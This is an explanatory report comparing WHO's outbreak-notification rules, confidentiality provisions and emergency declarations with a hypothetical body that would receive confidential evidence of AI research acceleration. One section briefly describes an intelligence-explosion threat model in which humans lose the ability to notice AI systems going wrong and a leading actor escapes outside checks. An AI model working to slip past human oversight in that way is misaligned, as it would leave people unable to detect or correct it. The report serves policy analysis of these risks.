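# WHO emergency declarations and confidential outbreak reports as a model for warnings about AI acceleration

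## What are the International Health Regulations, and why compare an AI warning body with them?

The International Health Regulations (the Regulations) are the binding international rules on how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks and other health events that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system. Governments report outbreaks to WHO, partly in confidence, and it decides when to tell other governments, when to tell the public and when to declare an international emergency. An international body that collected confidential evidence about the speed of AI progress would face much the same decisions. WHO has made such decisions under the present rules since 2007, so its record is a natural place to look for guidance. It is less clear how far that record applies to AI, because reporting an outbreak is very different from reporting a research programme.

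WHO, the United Nations' specialised agency for health, was founded in 1948 and is based in Geneva. Its highest authority is the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states, which approves the budget and chooses the organisation's head, the Director-General. Voluntary contributions, which donors often earmark for particular purposes, made up 83% of WHO's revenue in 2024–2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026), a guide from an American health policy organisation. The United States, long the largest donor, announced in January 2026 that it had completed its withdrawal. That left 193 members, though WHO has questioned whether a country can leave with its dues unpaid. WHO depends on governments for its funds and for much of its information.

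### From a short list of diseases to any event

International rules on outbreaks are older than WHO. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* traces them to an 1851 conference in Paris, which proposed common quarantine measures against cholera, plague and yellow fever. The World Health Assembly adopted WHO's first version in 1951, covering six diseases, and gave the rules roughly their present name in 1969. By 1981, after smallpox had been eradicated, they covered only the three diseases of 1851. They did not apply to new diseases, however dangerous.

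The old rules had other problems besides the narrow list. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, point out that the rules let WHO use only information supplied by governments and gave it no means of investigating a risk quickly. Governments often failed to report even the listed diseases. They also routinely imposed heavier trade and travel restrictions on countries with outbreaks than the rules allowed.

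Those two habits reinforced each other. In a talk recorded in *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit*, the epidemiologist David Heymann explained that countries notified WHO, WHO sent out a weekly bulletin, and other countries then took whatever countermeasures they thought necessary. Some governments kept quiet to protect their economies, since WHO passed each report straight to the countries most likely to punish them for it.

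WHO began revising the rules in 1995, and the work took a decade. One reason appears in a paper that WHO prepared for the 2003 Assembly. The new system had to be sensitive enough to detect new diseases, but it also had to avoid stigmatising countries, or needlessly damaging their trade and travel, because of invalid reports from unofficial sources. A more sensitive system usually produces more false alarms, so the drafters had to balance the two aims.

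### SARS, 2002–2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal form of pneumonia, made the revision urgent. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first known case to 16 November 2002, in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province. A Canadian-built program that scans news feeds and online discussions gave WHO some of the earliest hints of the outbreak. The first official report, of 305 cases and five deaths, reached WHO on 11 February 2003, twelve weeks after the first known case.

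Ten days later a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong, and was already ill himself, checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least twelve other guests and visitors. Within days people from the hotel had started outbreaks in hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi and Singapore, and others had taken the virus home to Toronto and elsewhere. Hospital staff did not know that a new disease existed, so they treated the first patients without protective equipment and fell ill themselves.

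China's official case counts repeatedly proved too low. On 17 March China told WHO that the Guangdong outbreak had tapered off. On 26 March it raised the province's count through the end of February to 792 cases and 31 deaths. In mid-April a WHO team in Beijing estimated that the city might have as many as 200 cases, when the official figure was 37. A few days later the authorities announced 339 previously undisclosed cases. Worldwide, the disease killed 774 of the 8,096 people known to have been infected.

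The early silence about SARS in Guangdong broke no reporting duty, because the Regulations then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. To explain the silence, Baker and Fidler cite China's initial fear that disclosure would harm its economy and foreign trade. The same fear had weakened reporting under the old rules. WHO concluded that the lack of open reporting had made further international spread "almost inevitable", and called concealment a stop-gap that damages a country's credibility and, in the end, does more economic harm. WHO contrasted this with Viet Nam, which reported promptly, asked for help at once and on 28 April became the first country to stop local transmission.

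SARS also gave some evidence that warnings work. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and a rare emergency travel advisory three days later. WHO reported that countries that imported cases after that either prevented further transmission or kept additional cases very low, except for provinces in China. WHO was assessing its own work, and it acknowledged that some countries had other advantages, such as the planning the United States had done after the anthrax letters of 2001. Still, many hospital staff in newly affected countries named the advisory as one reason they had spotted and isolated cases so quickly. If they were right, an earlier alert might have prevented a good deal of harm in the hospitals in Hanoi and Hong Kong.

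The Assembly acted on 28 May 2003, while the outbreak was still going on. Its resolution, described in WHO's *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003), confirmed WHO's authority to check outbreaks using unofficial as well as official sources and to investigate on the spot when necessary. Governments stepped up the negotiations in 2004, and on 23 May 2005 the Assembly adopted the new Regulations, which took effect in June 2007. The revision had begun before SARS, but the outbreak showed governments how much the old rules could harm them.

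### What the 2005 Regulations are

The new Regulations replaced the closed list of diseases with a rule covering any illness or medical condition that does or could seriously harm people, whatever its origin. They therefore apply to laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks as well as natural outbreaks. Governments must promptly notify WHO of events that might amount to an international emergency. WHO may also take up reports from other sources, such as news media or private organisations, and ask the government concerned to confirm or deny them. WHO's *International Health Regulations* says the organisation must maintain "the global public health early warning function" and coordinate the international response.

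The International Health Regulations, and any later amendments, bind every WHO member that does not object by a deadline, whereas a treaty normally binds only the states that act to join it. States outside WHO can join too, and membership is nearly universal. *Update from the World Health Organization* (Shideed and Barragán Montes) counts 197 parties, including Palestine, which joined in December 2025. It lists the United States among nine parties still under the text as it stood before the 2024 amendments, but KFF reports that the American government considers itself no longer bound by the Regulations at all.

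WHO cannot punish a government that breaks the rules, and it needs permission to send a team into a country. In 2003 its experts had to wait until 2 April for permission to visit Guangdong. When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, they added a committee to help with implementation, but that committee cannot impose penalties either. WHO can ask questions, offer help, and tell others what it knows. Most of its leverage comes from telling others, which is also most of what a reporting government has to fear.

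The most conspicuous way for WHO to tell the world is for the Director-General to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) define a PHEIC as an extraordinary event that, in the Director-General's judgement, meets two conditions:

- it poses a public health risk to other countries, because disease may spread across borders, and
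- it may call for countries to coordinate their response.

Both parts of the definition concern what might happen. The Regulations define a public health risk as a likelihood, so the disease need not have crossed a border yet, and the coordinated response need only be a possibility. The definition sets no threshold for cases or deaths. A fixed number would be easier to apply and harder to argue about, but an outbreak might reach it only after the best chance of containing it had passed. Without a number, somebody has to exercise judgement, usually early and with little information.

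### The AI side of the comparison

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems instead of people to do AI research and development, including writing code, running experiments, producing training data and deciding what to try next. It is well under way. In August 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, estimated that AI systems completed about a quarter of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision.

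A feedback loop makes this more than an ordinary gain in productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out the loop step by step. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI system that can do a researcher's job gives its owner, in effect, as many extra researchers as the available computers can run. Those researchers build a better system, which enlarges and speeds up the workforce again. Older technologies have loops of this kind too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But people still did most of the work in those cases, whereas AI systems could come to do nearly all of it here.

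If the loop is strong enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. But good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, experiments need scarce computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training a large model can take three months or more whether people or AI systems run it. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they think an intelligence explosion is possible and that the stakes justify preparing for one now.

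They worry that dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than defences against them. For instance, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine still needs factories and clinics. People who no longer do the research could also lose the ability to notice when AI systems go wrong, and a company or state that got far enough ahead might escape every outside check on its power. Legal and physical safeguards can take years to build, so a warning is most useful to governments when it comes early.

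AI acceleration evidence means data on how far companies have automated AI R&D and how much this speeds up AI progress. It includes the share of research contributions made by AI systems, how quickly training becomes more efficient, and how a company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI labour. Only the companies hold much of this data. They use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate a large part of its research without any outward sign. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but coverage is patchy, and existing reporting laws either neglect internal use or do not specify which indicators a company must report.

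Companies that hold such evidence would share it only in confidence, mainly because of competition. Automating AI research would be a major commercial advantage, and a detailed account of what is working and how much computing power goes into it would help rivals copy it. Reports of internal AI systems misbehaving would also be embarrassing, at the least.

Governments have a more serious reason for secrecy. An intelligence explosion might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and a rival that saw this coming could be tempted to threaten or strike first. A government whose companies were pulling ahead would hardly want to announce it, and one whose companies were falling behind might also prefer to keep quiet. Secrecy might even serve the public, because proof that automated research works could encourage everyone else to hurry. Governments and companies would therefore be less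 willing to share the evidence openly than in confidence, though they might not share it in confidence either.

In this report, a "warning body" is a hypothetical international organisation that would receive evidence of AI acceleration in confidence and be allowed to warn governments or the public. No treaty has created one. Chan and colleagues ask for less. They want companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors, and countries to agree norms on reporting early-warning indicators. The question here is what rules a warning body would need for others to share evidence with it and for it to still be useful.

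### The problem the two share

A body that publishes reports too readily stops receiving them, and the old weekly bulletin is a fair example. Staying silent too long leaves the people it exists to warn unprepared, as hospital staff were for SARS, though much of the silence in that case came from a government and not from WHO.

A good warning system collects many reports that come to nothing, because the early reports it most needs are also the most likely to be wrong. Baker and Fidler note that because the 2005 Regulations aim to catch every serious event, WHO will not declare most of the events it hears about to be emergencies. If it published every notification at once, countries would lose trade and tourists over outbreaks that soon died out, and would learn to wait until they were certain before reporting. An AI company that reported a sudden jump in research speed might likewise find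 a month later that it had measured the jump badly.

Publishing one government's report may help everyone else in that outbreak, but it can also discourage other governments from reporting later, and WHO may never know which reports it missed. The harm from withholding a report is far easier to see, because there are patients to count. An organisation that judged itself only by its visible failures would therefore probably publish too much.

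The 2005 Regulations use two methods to discourage governments from hiding outbreaks. WHO keeps much of what a government tells it confidential until certain conditions are met. It also gathers information from other sources, so a government gains less by hiding an outbreak than it once did. Those sources can reveal an outbreak because sick people go to clinics, doctors talk, and travellers carry the infection abroad. A speed-up inside an AI company may not leave similar evidence, so a warning body might have to rely much more on what companies and governments chose to tell it.

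## What must a government tell WHO, and how quickly?

A government must tell WHO about any event on its territory that might amount to a PHEIC, and must do so within 24 hours of assessing it. The Regulations call such a report a notification. Each government designates a focal point, a national office that WHO can reach at all hours, to send notifications and answer WHO's questions.

Officials could disagree about which events "might amount to" an emergency, so Annex 2 of the Regulations contains a flow chart, called the decision instrument, for working out which ones they must report.

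### The decision instrument

A government must notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio, SARS or human influenza caused by a new subtype. The chart classes every such case as unusual and potentially serious, so officials have no judgement to make. The 2005 chart, reproduced in WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, limits the polio entry to wild-type virus. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005*, a protocol for the British focal point that includes the 2024 amendments, lists polioviruses without that limit.

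Officials must always assess cases of a second set of diseases, but need not always report them to WHO. The set consists of cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg. All of these have spread quickly across borders and done serious harm. But some countries see cases every year, and requiring them to report every case would presumably swamp WHO with routine reports. Governments can add diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue.

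Governments must also assess any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* mentions contaminated food, natural disasters, and chemical and radiological events. The 2024 amendments added a specific reference to clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, this change should help countries detect and report unknown SARS-type outbreaks. Officials must assess such a cluster but may conclude that they need not notify WHO of it.

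To assess an event, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A government must notify WHO if it answers "yes" to any two of the questions. With fewer, it can wait, but it should reassess the event when more information arrives. The question about travel and trade concerns how other governments will react, so an event can become notifiable partly because neighbouring countries are likely to overreact.

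None of the questions has a numerical threshold. Annex 2 includes non-binding guidance, *Examples for the Application of the Decision Instrument*. For example, it suggests that officials judging seriousness consider whether cases or deaths are high for that place, time and population, and whether the event could have a large impact later even if it has not had one yet.

### Two cases in an invented country

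A government must notify WHO when someone is infected with an influenza subtype that does not normally circulate in people, however mild the illness. Suppose a poultry worker develops a fever and sore eyes, recovers within three days and infects nobody. If a laboratory finds such a subtype, the government must still report the case. Most people would have little immunity to a new subtype, so it could cause a pandemic if it began to spread between people, and an isolated early case may be the only warning.

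Under the British protocol, the focal point notifies WHO within 24 hours of a laboratory confirming the case, after getting the health ministry's approval. If officials strongly suspect such a case but have no confirmation, the focal point may discuss it with WHO, but the protocol does not require it to.

Suppose seven people in Varenia's capital develop severe pneumonia within two weeks. Tests for the usual causes are negative. One patient has died, and another is a nurse who had cared for one of the others. The illness matches none of the listed diseases, but the 2024 amendments specifically mention this kind of cluster, so officials must go through the four questions.

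Seven cases is not many for a large city, but the nurse's illness suggests that the disease can pass between people. The potential impact is therefore high, and most officials would call the event serious. It is also unusual, because nobody can identify the cause. With two "yes" answers, Varenia must notify WHO even if it does not yet know whether the disease will reach other countries.

A more reluctant official could disagree on the same facts. Laboratories often fail to find the cause of a pneumonia, the nurse may have caught something else, and seven cases in winter could be chance. If the official decides that the cluster is not unusual, the duty to notify depends on predictions about spread and trade, which are even easier to dispute. COVID-19 was first noticed as a similar cluster in Wuhan.

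The always-notify list removes this room for argument, but it can only include dangers that somebody has already identified. A similar list of AI developments would have the same limit. The four questions cover new dangers, but they rely on the judgement of officials who may have reasons to prefer one answer.

### Articles 6 to 10

Article 6 contains the main duty to notify. The government must report the event and any health measures it has taken in response, and then keep sending WHO details such as laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the numbers of cases and deaths. It should also report the difficulties it faces and the help it needs.

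If a government has evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may be a PHEIC, Article 7 requires it to give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin. That last clause matters most for a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, which a government might otherwise keep secret as a security matter.

Article 8 covers events that do not require notification, particularly those that officials know too little about to complete the chart. Under the 2005 text, a government "may" keep WHO informed and consult it about what to do. Since the 2024 amendments, it "should" do so in a timely manner, which is stronger encouragement but still not an obligation. Varenia's reluctant official could use Article 8 to tell WHO about the pneumonia cluster without classing it as a possible international emergency, under the same confidentiality rules as a notification. The UK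 government encourages its focal point to have such conversations, though these too need the ministry's approval.

Under Article 9, WHO must consult the government concerned before acting on an unofficial report. WHO may keep the source's identity confidential only where it can justify doing so. This gives fairly weak protection to a doctor who contacts WHO against the government's wishes.

Under the same article, a government that finds evidence of a health risk outside its own territory, through an infected traveller, a disease-carrying insect or contaminated goods, must as far as practicable tell WHO within 24 hours. A neighbour could therefore report a sick traveller from Varenia even if Varenia said nothing about its pneumonia cluster.

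Article 10 covers verification, in which WHO asks a government about a report from another source. Within 24 hours the government must answer or at least acknowledge the request, and provide whatever public health information it has about the event. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk, which can include organising international support for an on-site investigation, though the government can decline the offer.

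### When the clock starts

The 24-hour limit on notification covers only the last step of a longer process. Most of the deadlines below appear in *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties*, a summary of the rules by the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives.

| Stage | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| From the first illness until somebody notices an unusual event | No fixed limit |
| Local health workers report what they know | "Immediately" |
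| National officials assess an urgent event | 48 hours |
| The government notifies WHO | 24 hours after the assessment |
| The government replies to a verification request | 24 hours after the request |

A government could meet every deadline and still notify WHO three days after an urgent report reached national officials, which could be weeks or months after the first patient fell ill. The government also decides for itself whether a report is urgent and when its assessment is complete.

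A reporting deadline that ran from the first case would put many governments in breach before they knew anything was wrong, because researchers usually work out when an outbreak began only afterwards. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, for example, dates the start of an outbreak by the earliest known symptoms, hospital stay or medical visit. Such a deadline would also discourage governments from looking for earlier cases, since each one they found would make their report look later.

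A long delay does not by itself prove that a government broke the 24-hour limit, because the limit runs from when officials assess the outbreak. Even under the present Regulations, the twelve-week gap before China's first official report of SARS would not establish a breach. WHO would need to know when officials had made their assessment, and most of the evidence for that would be in the government's own files.

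Verification partly solves this problem, because WHO starts that clock itself by sending a request. A government can still answer vaguely, but it can no longer say that it is still deciding whether to contact WHO. WHO must first have heard about the event from another source.

### How consistently officials use the chart

Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) ran the fullest test of agreement between focal points in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* They sent ten invented events to 193 focal points, and 142 answered. Seven public health experts judged the same events, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if at least five of the experts gave it.

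On events that the experts would have notified, typically 82% of focal points agreed with them, and never fewer than 76%. On events that the experts would not have notified, typically 51% agreed, which is about the level of chance. The focal points' errors therefore leaned towards reporting too much.

One of the events was a pneumonia outbreak that had killed health workers, rather like the Varenian cluster. Most focal points would have notified WHO of it, but they split almost evenly on whether it carried a significant risk of international spread. Notification requires only two "yes" answers to the four questions, which seems to have helped officials reach the same decision despite disagreeing on a difficult question.

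However, Haustein and colleagues found that 64% of focal points broke the rule at least once, for instance by answering "yes" twice and then deciding not to notify. The events were also invented, with no trade at stake and no minister to persuade, and participants may have wanted to appear conscientious. The results are therefore better evidence of how officials read the chart than of what their governments would do.

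*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the chart itself on 175 real past events. One investigator applied the four questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's decisions, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

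| | Chart says notify | Chart says do not notify |
|---|---|---|
| Of international concern (46 events) | 44 | 2 |
| Not of international concern (129 events) | 80 | 49 |

The chart flagged nearly every important event, but almost two-thirds of the events it flagged turned out not to matter internationally. The investigator's answers matched the experts' judgments in hindsight only about half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness, and 81% of the time on international spread. Edelstein and colleagues think the false alarms are acceptable while governments send few notifications, because missing a dangerous outbreak is far worse than checking a harmless one. They warn that the burden would grow if governments used the chart more often.

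Their test was limited because it covered only emerging infections and the investigator would have recognised some famous outbreaks. Even so, false alarms on roughly this scale strengthen the case against publishing every notification as soon as it arrives.

### How long reporting takes

A chart that flags the right events helps only if officials learn of those events and their governments report them to WHO. Haustein and colleagues cite a 2009 WHO audit that found that focal points "are not yet a major source of early information". They think weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic pressure are more likely causes than the chart. Berman and Sharma (2024), in *The New Amendments to the International Health Regulations*, put more weight on economic pressure, which they think still gives governments strong incentives to delay reporting.

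The best recent figures on delay come from Africa and suggest that much of it occurs before any official has a decision to make. For outbreaks between 2017 and 2019, *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports a median of eight or nine days to detection, depending on the country's income group, and another two or three days to notification. The slowest quarter of outbreaks took around four weeks or more to detect. Detection may have been slower than these figures indicate, because they exclude the 38% of the 296 outbreaks that had no usable detection date.

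Moussana, Diallo and colleagues (2026), in *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process*, examined 83 African outbreaks from 2024. The median time from the first illness to a patient's arrival at a health facility was four days, and only 40% of outbreaks met the target of less than three. Notification, which in this study means a report within the country and not to WHO, usually took less than a day, but it took 103 days in one meningitis outbreak. The drop from eight or nine days in the earlier study to four is only weak evidence of improvement, because health ministries supplied the data in questionnaires without outside checks, and the two studies may use different definitions.

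Laboratory testing adds another delay, which matters most for the always-notify diseases. Moussana and colleagues found a median of 47 days between taking a sample and reporting the result in polio outbreaks, partly because some samples may need to go to specialised laboratories abroad. If a government starts its 24 hours at confirmation, as the UK does, it could notify WHO of a polio case about seven weeks after a doctor took the sample and still be on time.

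### Hearing about outbreaks from other sources

ProMED, an online service that circulates outbreak reports, and automated systems that scan the news can alert WHO to events that no focal point has reported. WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, uses AI to search thousands of public sources each day. More than 125 member states and over 4,000 experts now take part, according to allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026).

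The 2009 audit implies that WHO was then getting most of its early information from sources other than focal points, but the share is hard to estimate reliably. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* traced who first made each of 398 outbreaks public between 1996 and 2009. Even a complete record of public reports cannot show who told WHO first, because a government may have notified WHO in confidence days before a newspaper reported the outbreak.

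Unofficial reports do most to discourage governments from hiding outbreaks in places with journalists, internet access and doctors who feel able to talk. A search system may find much less about an outbreak in a remote area, or under a government that punishes people for discussing it.

WHO (2026) wants every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours of its appearance. It announced the goal on 12 October 2026, as part of a five-year strategy for its pandemic intelligence centre in Berlin. The goal is not legally binding, and the deadline for notifying WHO still runs from assessment. But the goal covers the stage for which the Regulations set no fixed limit, and it is far more demanding than the three-day target that most of the African outbreaks missed in 2024.

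Better search software will probably not be enough to reach the 24-hour goal. In Moussana and colleagues' study, the typical patient had been ill for four days before reaching a health facility, and until then there may be nothing online to find. AllAfrica reports that the strategy also supports national surveillance staff and laboratories, including through a programme under way in more than 83 countries. Progress will probably depend more on that work and on whether sick people can get to a clinic sooner.

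## When may WHO pass on what a government told it in confidence?

WHO may pass a government's confidential report to other governments if the reporting government agrees or if one of the conditions in Article 11 of the Regulations is met. Broadly, these conditions are that WHO has declared an emergency, confirmed that the disease has crossed a border, found evidence that the country is unlikely to contain it, or concluded that travel or trade requires immediate international measures. WHO must consult the reporting government first but does not need its permission. The rule for releasing the information to the public is stricter.

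### What WHO may do with a confidential report

Article 11 requires WHO to send all governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a public health risk. It makes a large exception for information that governments give WHO through notifications, consultations about events that don't require notification, and reports of risks they have spotted abroad. WHO may use this information to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but must not make it "generally available" to other governments until a release condition applies.

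Suppose Varenia notifies WHO of its seven pneumonia cases. WHO can question the health ministry, assess the risk and send laboratory supplies, but it cannot circulate the report to Varenia's neighbours. The word "generally" may allow WHO to contact a single neighbour, for instance to trace a bus passenger, but the Regulations do not define the word.

WHO must tell other international organisations at once if a notified event falls within their remit. The 2005 text named only the International Atomic Energy Agency. The 2024 amendments extended the rule to any competent intergovernmental body. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, expect WHO to apply it to the agencies for food and agriculture, animal health and the environment. A confidential report of bird flu in a farm worker could therefore reach several organisations before any other government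 sees it.

The exception does not mention information that WHO gets from newspapers or from a government's answer to a verification request. On a plain reading, WHO may send this information to any government that needs it, once WHO has tried to verify it. So a government that reports an outbreak itself gets more protection than one that waits for WHO to ask. This is probably a weak incentive to report early, because a government that waited could argue that its answer counts as a notification and deserves the same protection.

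### The release conditions

Any one of the release conditions is enough to let WHO share a report. The general duty then applies again, and WHO must send other governments the information they need.

WHO may release a report once the Director-General determines that the event is a PHEIC. He did so for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda on 17 May 2026, two days before the speech to member states that appears in HIFA's *World Health Assembly, 18–23 May 2026 (5) WHO Director-General's address* (2026). Article 11 then no longer prevented WHO from circulating what the two governments had told it. The 2024 amendments added the words "including a pandemic emergency" to this condition, which makes no practical difference because every pandemic emergency is also a PHEIC. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows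 no other change to Article 11.

WHO may also release a report after confirming evidence that the infection or contamination has spread internationally. If a traveller flew home from Varenia, developed pneumonia, and tested positive for a virus that laboratories had also found in the Varenian patients, WHO could tell every government without declaring an emergency. But WHO must confirm the spread by accepted epidemiological methods, which is difficult when nobody has identified the disease. Until a test existed, WHO might have unexplained pneumonia cases in two countries and no way to show that they were related. Other travellers would probably be infected before WHO could confirm the link.

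The next condition can apply before the disease has crossed a border. It requires evidence either that control measures are unlikely to stop international spread because of the nature of the hazard, or that the country lacks the capacity to carry them out. A virus carried by migrating birds might meet the first requirement, since isolating patients would not stop the birds from spreading it. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) illustrates the kind of evidence that might meet the second. In June 2026 it described Ebola detection in the Democratic Republic of the Congo as severely constrained by too few staff, limited logistics and insecurity. WHO had already declared an emergency by then, but such findings would probably have justified release without one.

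The capacity test treats countries unequally. If a rich country and a poor one reported identical outbreaks, WHO could release the poor country's report sooner because its health service was less likely to cope. This makes sense for public health, because the poor country's neighbours are in more danger. But it also means that the countries least able to detect outbreaks have the least assurance that WHO will keep their reports confidential.

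Finally, WHO may release a report if the movement of people or goods that may be affected requires immediate international control measures. Suppose a factory discovers a toxin in infant formula that it exported last week. Other governments need to recall the tins before any baby falls ill, so waiting for a confirmed case abroad would be too late. An outbreak on a ship can be just as urgent. The hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship *Hondius* in spring 2026 caused only 13 cases, three of them fatal, but health authorities had to follow up people who had left the ship in Tenerife or shared flights from Saint Helena and South Africa.

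Only the first of these conditions involves a formal declaration. WHO can judge the others without convening the Emergency Committee, so it can warn governments about an event well before it is ready to declare an international emergency.

### Consultation and refusal

WHO must consult the government concerned before it releases information. The Regulations do not give that government a veto, although PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness efforts* reported that WHO cannot publish information about an outbreak without the country's approval. In practice, a government's objections may still deter WHO from releasing a report, because WHO needs the same government's cooperation for case counts, samples and permission to send a team.

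The Regulations also set no time limit for this consultation. By contrast, when the Director-General and a government disagree about whether an event is a PHEIC, they have 48 hours to agree before the decision moves to the next stage.

Article 10(4) also covers cases where a government does not accept WHO's offer to help assess a possible PHEIC. If the size of the risk justifies it, WHO "should" share what it knows with other governments, while taking the first government's views into account and continuing to encourage it to accept. The 2005 text used "may". Phelan and Gostin read the new wording as active encouragement to share, but it still does not oblige WHO to do so.

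Article 10(4) lets WHO share information without meeting any of the release conditions. If Varenia refused a WHO team, it could lose the confidentiality it would have kept by accepting one. However, the Regulations do not specify how this power fits with Article 11 when the information came from the government's own notification, so a cautious legal adviser might tell WHO to share only what it had learned elsewhere.

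A government can also stall without refusing. Varenia could thank WHO for the offer and promise to consider it, and Article 10 sets no time limit after which its silence counts as a refusal. Even where a deadline exists, governments often miss it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO's Work in Health Emergencies*, reports that WHO sent governments 255 verification requests in 2025 and that they answered only 61% of them within the required 24 hours. WHO's figures do not show how many of the other hundred or so they answered late and how many they never answered.

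### Telling the public

Article 11(4) governs what WHO may tell the public about events that governments have reported to it. WHO may, but does not have to, publish information that it was entitled to share with other governments and has already shared with them. It may do so only if other information about the same event is already public and there is a need for authoritative and independent information.

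Under this rule, WHO generally cannot be the first to tell the public about an outbreak it knows of only from a government's notification. If the Varenian disease had spread to a neighbouring country but no journalist had noticed, WHO could tell every health ministry in the world but could not tell any hospitals. Once a newspaper had published even a sketchy report, WHO could publish its own account. An outbreak in a country with a free press is therefore likely to become public sooner than the same outbreak in a country that censors the news.

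A PHEIC is different because WHO announces the declaration publicly. After the United States and Mexico notified WHO of a new influenza virus in 2009, it sent advice to governments through their focal points and also published the advice on its website, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. The restriction on publishing matters most for the many events that WHO never declares emergencies.

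### How many events reach each audience

WHO shares confidential information with governments mainly through the Event Information Site, a password-protected website that has operated since 2007. *Global public health intelligence*, an account of WHO's working practices, explains that only focal points, authorised WHO staff and selected intergovernmental organisations can read it. Each posting describes the event, answers the four questions from the decision instrument, summarises WHO's risk assessment and gives advice. The postings are not very secret, since countries had designated 1,067 users by the end of 2023, or about five each, according to WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

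WHO has published Disease Outbreak News online for the public since 1996. The page receives an estimated 2.6 million visits a year, according to *Reporting trends and seasonality in the World Health Organization's Disease Outbreak News*. WHO chooses which events to report based on the tests in Article 11(4), the need for international help, and the likely public interest. WHO notes in *Disease Outbreak News (DONs)* that the reports are not a complete list of the events it is responding to.

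The most recent annual figures for each audience come from different years, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Audience | Channel | Events |
|---|---|---|
| WHO and the government concerned | Notifications, consultations and verification | 472 assessed in 2025, of which WHO substantiated 396 |
| All governments | Event Information Site | 88 events in 33 countries in 2025; 47 single-country events in 2023 |
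| The public | Disease Outbreak News | 51 single-country events and 7 multi-country events in 2023 |

In 2025 WHO posted updates for all governments on 88 events, about one for every four or five that it substantiated. The true share could be lower, because some of the 88 may have begun in earlier years. Many of the remaining events presumably posed little risk to other countries, and WHO has to share only what other governments need. Others may have stayed confidential because no release condition applied. The published totals do not separate these two groups, so they cannot show how often confidentiality kept a useful warning from other governments.

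In 2023 WHO reported slightly more single-country events publicly than it posted on the confidential site. The site also carried 44 announcements, mostly about multi-country events, and the totals do not show how many events appeared in both places. Still, the totals suggest that WHO does not withhold many outbreaks from the public after telling all governments about them. There is a bigger gap between what WHO knows and what it tells other governments.

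Public reporting seems to have slowed since 2023. WHO published 67 *Disease Outbreak News* updates that year, but its page lists nine between the start of 2026 and 8 May, less than half the earlier rate. Fewer events may have met the criteria, but Ramakrishnan also cites an oversight committee's finding that WHO's emergencies workforce had shrunk by 23%.

WHO filters out almost all the signals it scans before it reaches any of these decisions. Between 15 and 21 June 2026, for example, its surveillance teams scanned about 666,000 raw signals from digital sources. They examined 36 more closely, escalated 23 and verified four new events. WHO published one Disease Outbreak News report that week, on the Ebola epidemic it had declared an emergency a month earlier.

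### The case for confidentiality

Governments that report outbreaks have most to fear from other governments, which can close borders and ban imports. Keeping a report from the public would therefore do little to protect the reporting government if WHO still shared it with foreign officials. This helps explain why Article 11 restricts what WHO may tell other governments.

A government that reports an outbreak openly may face travel bans. After South Africa shared information in November 2021 on omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, a number of high-income countries banned travellers from several southern African states (Ravelo, 2024, *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?*). Confidentiality could not have hidden omicron for long, and other countries had an obvious interest in knowing about it, but a health minister deciding whether to report an unexplained cluster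 would still remember the bans. If the minister can rely on WHO to keep the report confidential at first, the government can get help while the facts are uncertain and correct a mistake before it does harm.

There is some evidence that governments do report under these rules. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2024), which acts as WHO's office for the Americas, assessed 118 events in its region. National authorities were the initial source for 94 of them, or 80%, a higher share than in its previous report. This is much more encouraging than what the 2009 audit found about focal points worldwide.

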